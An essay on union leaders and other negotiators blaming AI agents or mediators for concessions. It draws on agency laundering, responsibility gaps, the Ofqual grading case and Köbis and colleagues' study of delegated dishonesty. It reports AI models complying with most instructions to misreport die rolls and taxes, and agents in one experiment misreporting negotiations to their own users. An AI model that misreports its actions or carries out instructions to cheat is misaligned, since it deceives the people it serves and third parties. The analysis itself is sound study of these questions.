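The British government tried to blame an algorithm after a real retreat in August 2020. It had cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual's algorithm, a statistical formula much simpler than the AI systems that negotiate, combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results.

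On 13 August, pupils received their A-level grades, which decide many university places. The algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm and others demanding Williamson's resignation. The government at first defended the results, but on 17 August it backed down and let pupils have either their teachers' proposed grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

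On 26 August, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Opposition politicians and teachers' unions blamed ministers instead. The formula had worked roughly as Williamson had asked, keeping grades from rising much above those of earlier years.

Two senior officials lost their posts. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's remark. The next day, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership" there. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, accused ministers of punishing officials for the ministers' mistakes. Williamson remained education secretary for another year.

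This resembles the hacking story that includes the developer. Williamson had set the goal and Ofqual had designed the means, and the head of Ofqual resigned while Williamson stayed. But the resignations are poor evidence of whom the public blamed, because Johnson decided whether Williamson kept his job. They do show that a human still had to answer for the machine after it was blamed.

The case also differs from a pay settlement because the protesters were angry about the original grades and wanted the government to back down. Johnson blamed the algorithm for those grades and had no need to blame anyone for the reversal, since few of the protesters would have called it a betrayal.

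The union leader could likewise say that the 8% came from a faulty AI forecast of what the employer could afford, and that she dropped the demand when she discovered the error. If her members believed her, coming down to 6% would look like a sensible correction rather than weakness, and she could claim the settlement as her own work. But they would ask why she had threatened a strike over a number she hadn't checked. And if she demanded 8% again next year, the employer could reply that she had already called that number a mistake.

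## What the excuse costs in honesty and accountability

Suppose the union leader blames a machine for the 6%, and both the members and the employer believe her. Whether she has treated them fairly depends on what actually happened.

Her attribution is true if an AI mediator proposed 6% to both sides, she accepted, and she tells the members exactly that. It is misleading if she quietly set her own AI agent to accept 6% or more and tells them that "the agent settled at 6%", which is accurate but leaves out her instruction, the fact they would most like to know. It is false if she ordered the agent to take 6% and says that it acted against her wishes.

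One more sentence can make a true attribution false. If she adds that she would have held out for 8% without the mediator, she is lying, because she would have taken 6% all along.

### Asking the machine

The employer can question the agent during the talks, and the union might let members question it afterwards. The rules AI developers publish for their models give some idea of how an honest system would answer. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, according to *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the constitution's statement that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that an earlier version of OpenAI's equivalent document included the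 rule "Do not lie".

An AI mediator that followed such rules could confirm that it had proposed 6%. An agent with a secret mandate could not deny that the mandate allowed 6%, but it could openly decline to discuss the subject. Anthropic lists Claude's principals as itself, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them. The employer on the other side of the negotiation is none of these, so an agent may have good reason not to tell it what the leader said in confidence. But unless the agent refuses all questions about mandates, people will guess what a refusal means.

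An honest agent could not support a leader who falsely blames it for a concession. She needs an agent that will lie for her, or one that nobody questions. The members would do better to check the agent's records than to rely on its answers, since some agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment misreported negotiations even to their own users.

### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham give an example that doesn't involve computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the authority, but she wants to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So she leaves the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone, and when her colleagues complain, she tells them the committee decided.

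Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. Their definition has five conditions, and the leader with a secret mandate seems to meet them all:

1. She is morally responsible for the matter, because the members elected her to negotiate their pay.
2. She gives something else a part in causing the outcome, by having the agent make the deal.
3. She credits it with a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability. Here she implies that the agent used its own independent judgement.
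4. This obscures how much she caused herself, because the members don't learn that she authorised 6%.
5. She therefore fails to account for something she is responsible for. The members ask why she took 6%, and she talks about the agent.

The first two conditions hold for anyone who uses an agent or a mediator, so they can't make the practice wrong by themselves. The third may be harmless too, since some mediators really are neutral. The objection depends on the last two, as Rubel and colleagues show by changing the story. In the new version, the head of department still expects the committee to abolish the subject, but she appoints the committee because she believes in running the department democratically. She isn't laundering anything, because she owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she formed the committee.

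A leader who uses an AI mediator because she thinks it is a fair way to settle pay is in a similar position, except that the committee could decide and the mediator can only propose. She therefore has to explain why she accepted the proposal as well as why she used the mediator. Saying "the mediator proposed it" explains only where the figure came from.

A criminal case suggests how she could answer both questions. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting, and a Wisconsin judge sentenced him after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons for it. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids laundering because the judge still has to justify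 the sentence.

The union leader could likewise say that the system proposed 6% and that she accepted because the strike fund would have run out in three weeks. That would be a full account, but the employer would also hear it and remember it next year. She would do better to say that similar unions had settled for about the same, if that was also one of her reasons. Either way, she gives up part of the excuse because she is defending the 6% as her own decision.

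### When the members gain from the deception

The members may have benefited from the misleading story about the agent. They got a 6% rise and avoided a strike that their leader thought would leave them worse off. If the story made that possible, it is hard to see at first what they have to complain about.

Rubel and colleagues answer that people can launder their agency even while doing their job properly. The head of department may have been right about phlogiston, but her colleagues were still entitled to know her reasons. The union's members also need the truth to decide whether to re-elect the leader, and whether to believe her the next time she says "nothing below 8%". If they vote on the settlement, they may approve it only because they think a tougher negotiator could not have undone the agent's mistake.

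The people a negotiator represents might agree to some concealment beforehand. For example, they could vote in January to let their negotiators keep mandates secret until the settlement expires. They would then have little reason to complain if a negotiator gave a misleading account of the AI's part in a concession, since they had accepted that they would not hear everything. The vote would not cover a false account, because they would have agreed only to wait for information, not to be lied to.

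The employer has less right to the truth than the members do, because negotiators expect each other to conceal their limits, although Rubel and colleagues count bargaining in good faith among people's general duties. But the leader can hardly tell the employer that her agent acted against her instructions while telling the members that it did what she wanted. So any lie she tells the employer will probably reach the members too.

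### Danaher's reply

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that it is sometimes good if nobody is responsible for a machine's decision. He is referring to tragic choices, in which two duties or values conflict and people will feel regret whichever they choose. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. People facing such choices may pretend there is no conflict, accept the burden of choosing, or pass the choice to somebody else.

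Handing a tragic choice to another person can just move the distress to them. Danaher's example is the content moderators who look at traumatic material so that social media users don't have to. A machine feels no such distress, so he thinks it can take over some tragic choices with less harm, provided that people don't insist on tracing the responsibility back to a human.

He answers the laundering objection by arguing that if nobody ought to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, then using a machine to avoid that responsibility hides nothing that matters. He compares this with two farmers who can't agree on a fair way to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to do it. They are responsible for going to the arbitrator, but they went so that they wouldn't have to divide the field themselves. He accepts that dishonest people could call a choice tragic to escape blame for it, so he wants open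 discussion before anyone delegates such a choice.

The secret mandate fails that requirement. The leader had already decided that she preferred 6% to a strike, so she used the mandate mainly to avoid the embarrassment of saying so, not to avoid a tragic choice. Settling is arguably always a little tragic, since a strike would hurt members without savings most and a settlement would disappoint those who were ready to fight. But a leader who accepts a mediator's proposal is more like a farmer who agrees to an arbitrator's line he could have rejected.

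Danaher's argument fits the question of how to divide the money, which is a different question in the same dispute. Suppose the lowest-paid members earn a third of the total wage bill. Giving them 8% and everyone else 5% would cost the employer the same as giving everyone 6%. Both groups have a fair claim, and some members will resent whatever the leader chooses. If the members agreed beforehand to let an AI decide, she could honestly tell them the division was not her choice.

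Even then, they would have to trust the AI's judgement. Danaher is willing to use systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing values, because making every trade-off explicit can increase the burden of choosing. But if union members can't see how the system weighs those values, they can't tell whether it favours the employer.

The opposite approach is for people to accept responsibility when the use of a machine leaves it unclear who is responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* defends a version of this for medicine, where a radiologist may defer to a system she cannot fully understand. A union leader who took this approach would tell members that she chose to rely on the AI and that they should blame her if they dislike the result. This would be honest, but she could then hardly use the AI as an excuse.

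### Refusing and attacking with the same words

A negotiator who can blame a machine for a concession can also blame it for a refusal. An employer might cap its agent's offer at a 5% raise and tell the union that "the system will not allow" more. The union can't easily tell whether the software's maker, the employer's bank or the employer itself chose that limit. If the union's agent has a minimum of 8%, both sides can blame software for a strike that neither wanted.

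Houston's school district gave teachers a similar answer. It used a program called EVAAS to rate them by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective left under the policy. The district said it could not correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. The program was proprietary, so teachers could not check how it had scored them. They sued, and a federal court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

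It had chosen a system that made corrections expensive, then cited the expense as a reason not to make them. Rubel and colleagues make a similar complaint about Uber. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick said of the company's higher fares at busy times, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the pricing system and used the prospect of higher fares to bring out drivers, which made those fares less likely.

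"The agent acted on its own" can excuse an attack as well as a concession. Suppose the employer's agent emails union members during the pay talks, threatening to dismiss anyone who strikes. If the employer blames the agent and withdraws the threat, the union has a reason to keep negotiating, which may be better for everyone than an argument about who ordered it. But if the union always accepts that explanation, the employer can try out threats at little risk.

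A discussion of autonomous weapons from the Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that people who knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes are responsible for those crimes, even if killing civilians was never its explicit goal. The excuse is most plausible when they didn't know what the weapon could do. That gives people who use AI agents a reason not to test them, so in the pay dispute, the union should ask both what the employer knew about its agent and whether it had tried to find out.

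### Getting a machine to cheat without telling it to

People may also prefer vague instructions because these let them get what they want without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and, for each roll, earned as many cents as the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them.

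| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

One study of 597 people assigned some of them to use the machine, and another of 801 people let them choose. The results were almost the same. The dial may exaggerate the dishonesty, because only one of its seven positions, full accuracy, counted as honest. Still, the differences are large, and the results were similar when the researchers changed the dial's labels.

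These results don't directly concern concessions, because telling an agent to accept 6% is not dishonest. But they suggest how a leader might mislead people about who was responsible for a concession without planning to. If her agent had a dial from "hold firm" to "reach a deal", she could turn it towards a deal and later say, correctly, that she had never mentioned 6%.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and an AI agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked AI agents for it more often. In this die game and another game about evading tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax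 game.

Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced this compliance the most. General reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models. All four, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and later models may refuse more often. None of the four had to bargain or explain a settlement to anyone.

If the leader told a human representative to accept 6% and then take the blame for disobeying her, the representative might refuse, or might agree and tell the members later. An AI agent would be less likely to object, and the leader could blame it without its cooperation.

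A leader can also influence the result through her choice of agent. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. A leader who picks a model known for making concessions makes much the same decision as one who writes instructions that allow them, but she leaves no written evidence of it in the instructions.

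Delegation sometimes makes people behave worse, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them more cooperative in a game where a group faces a shared risk. The effect may depend on whether people use the agent to commit themselves to cooperating or to avoid noticing what they are asking for.

### An excuse that wears out

Even a sincere leader loses credibility if she blames her agent every year. In an invented example, the members start out thinking there is a 90% chance that she is sincere and a 10% chance that she secretly tells her agent to settle. A sincere leader blames her agent only when it exceeds its mandate, which happens one year in ten, while an insincere leader blames hers six years in ten. If she blames it this year, the members should lower the chance that she is sincere to 60%. After a second year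 in a row, it falls to 20%, and after a third, to 4%. A sincere leader would also have replaced the agent by then.

A mediator's proposal loses its usefulness as an excuse in a different way, because it can be genuine every year. But if the leader demands 8%, the employer offers 4% and they settle on the mediator's 6% five years running, the members and the employer will learn that "nothing below 8%" means about 6%, and they will stop taking the demand seriously. By then the leader will hardly need an excuse, because nobody will think she has retreated, but she will have lost whatever she used to gain by demanding 8%.

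One leader's lie can also discredit the excuse for other leaders. If the leader of a well-known union says its agent disobeyed orders, and the records show that it followed them, members of other unions that use the same product will doubt the same excuse from their own leaders.

A human mediator has reasons to stop people from misusing her name. She needs future clients to believe that her proposals are her own, so she risks her livelihood if she presents the union leader's figure as an independent recommendation. She can refuse to do so, as one Community Relations Service mediator said he would. If somebody lies about what she proposed, she can contradict them as far as her duty of confidentiality allows. Her willingness to endorse 6% is therefore some evidence that the proposal is genuine.

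Blame doesn't harm software, which is why Danaher thinks it suitable for tragic choices. Blaming software spares a human mediator some unpleasantness, but because software has nothing to lose, its name on a proposal gives less assurance than a mediator's would. The company that sells the software has a reputation to protect, but it may care more about keeping the union as a customer than about correcting what the leader tells her members.

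### Four ways to keep the excuse honest

The parties can replace some of that assurance with rules. Each of the following arrangements protects something and gives something up.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the mediator before the dispute | The leader, from the suspicion that she asked for help because she was weak or picked a system that would suit her | The chance to choose a system for the particular dispute, and some of the pressure to settle without one |
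| Confidential acceptance | A side that says yes when the other says no | The members' chance to learn how their leader answered if the talks fail |
| Published mandates | The members, from a misleading account of what the agent was allowed to do | Bargaining room, because the employer can read the lowest acceptable figure |
| Logs opened only to an auditor | Private admissions, while making a false account risky | The members' chance to judge the records for themselves |

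Confidential acceptance makes it easier for the leader to lie to her members about what she accepted. If she accepts 6% but the employer refuses, she can tell them that she turned it down. The mediator can't reveal the truth without breaking its promise of confidentiality to her.

An auditor could catch that lie and check whether she had ordered her agent to concede. The union would have to secure access for the auditor when it bought the software, or a secretive supplier could leave its members no better informed than Houston's teachers. The audit should be automatic, because members would suspect any leader who declined an optional one. The auditor would probably have records to check, since Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

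The misleading attribution is the hardest for an auditor to handle. If the members ask only whether the agent settled at 6%, the auditor has to say yes. If they ask whether the leader had authorised 6%, an honest answer also reveals her limit to the employer. The auditor could wait until after the next pay talks to answer, but by then the members may already have re-elected the leader.
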